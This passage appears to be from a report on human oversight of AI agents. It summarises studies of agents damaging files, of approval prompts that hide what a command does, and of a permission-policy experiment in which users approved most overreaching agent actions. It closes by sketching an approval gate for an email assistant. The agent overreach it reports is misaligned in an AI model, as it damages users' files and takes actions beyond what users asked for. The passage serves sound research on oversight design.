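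*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80 of the 105, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't tell users enough to decide, for example by showing only `python3 setup.py`. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command like this on a single line.

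The evidence is mixed on whether reducing the number of prompts helps. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action separately. Another left the decisions to an automated reviewer. The third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

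The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of excessive actions this group stopped was 20 percentage points lower than in the group that handled every approval separately. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually said yes when asked. Users had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The groups differed in several ways, so the cause of the higher approval rate among people with fewer prompts is unclear, but the result is evidence against fatigue being the whole problem.

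For R7, the company can at least limit human decisions to the emails that need them. If 190 of the assistant's 200 daily emails go to people on the approved list, the gate can release those without any estimate. A judge can mark suspicious passages in the other ten, and the harness can show a person the full text and the address. A person can read ten emails a day properly, though Yan's participants had only about eleven prompts each and still approved most of what they should have refused.
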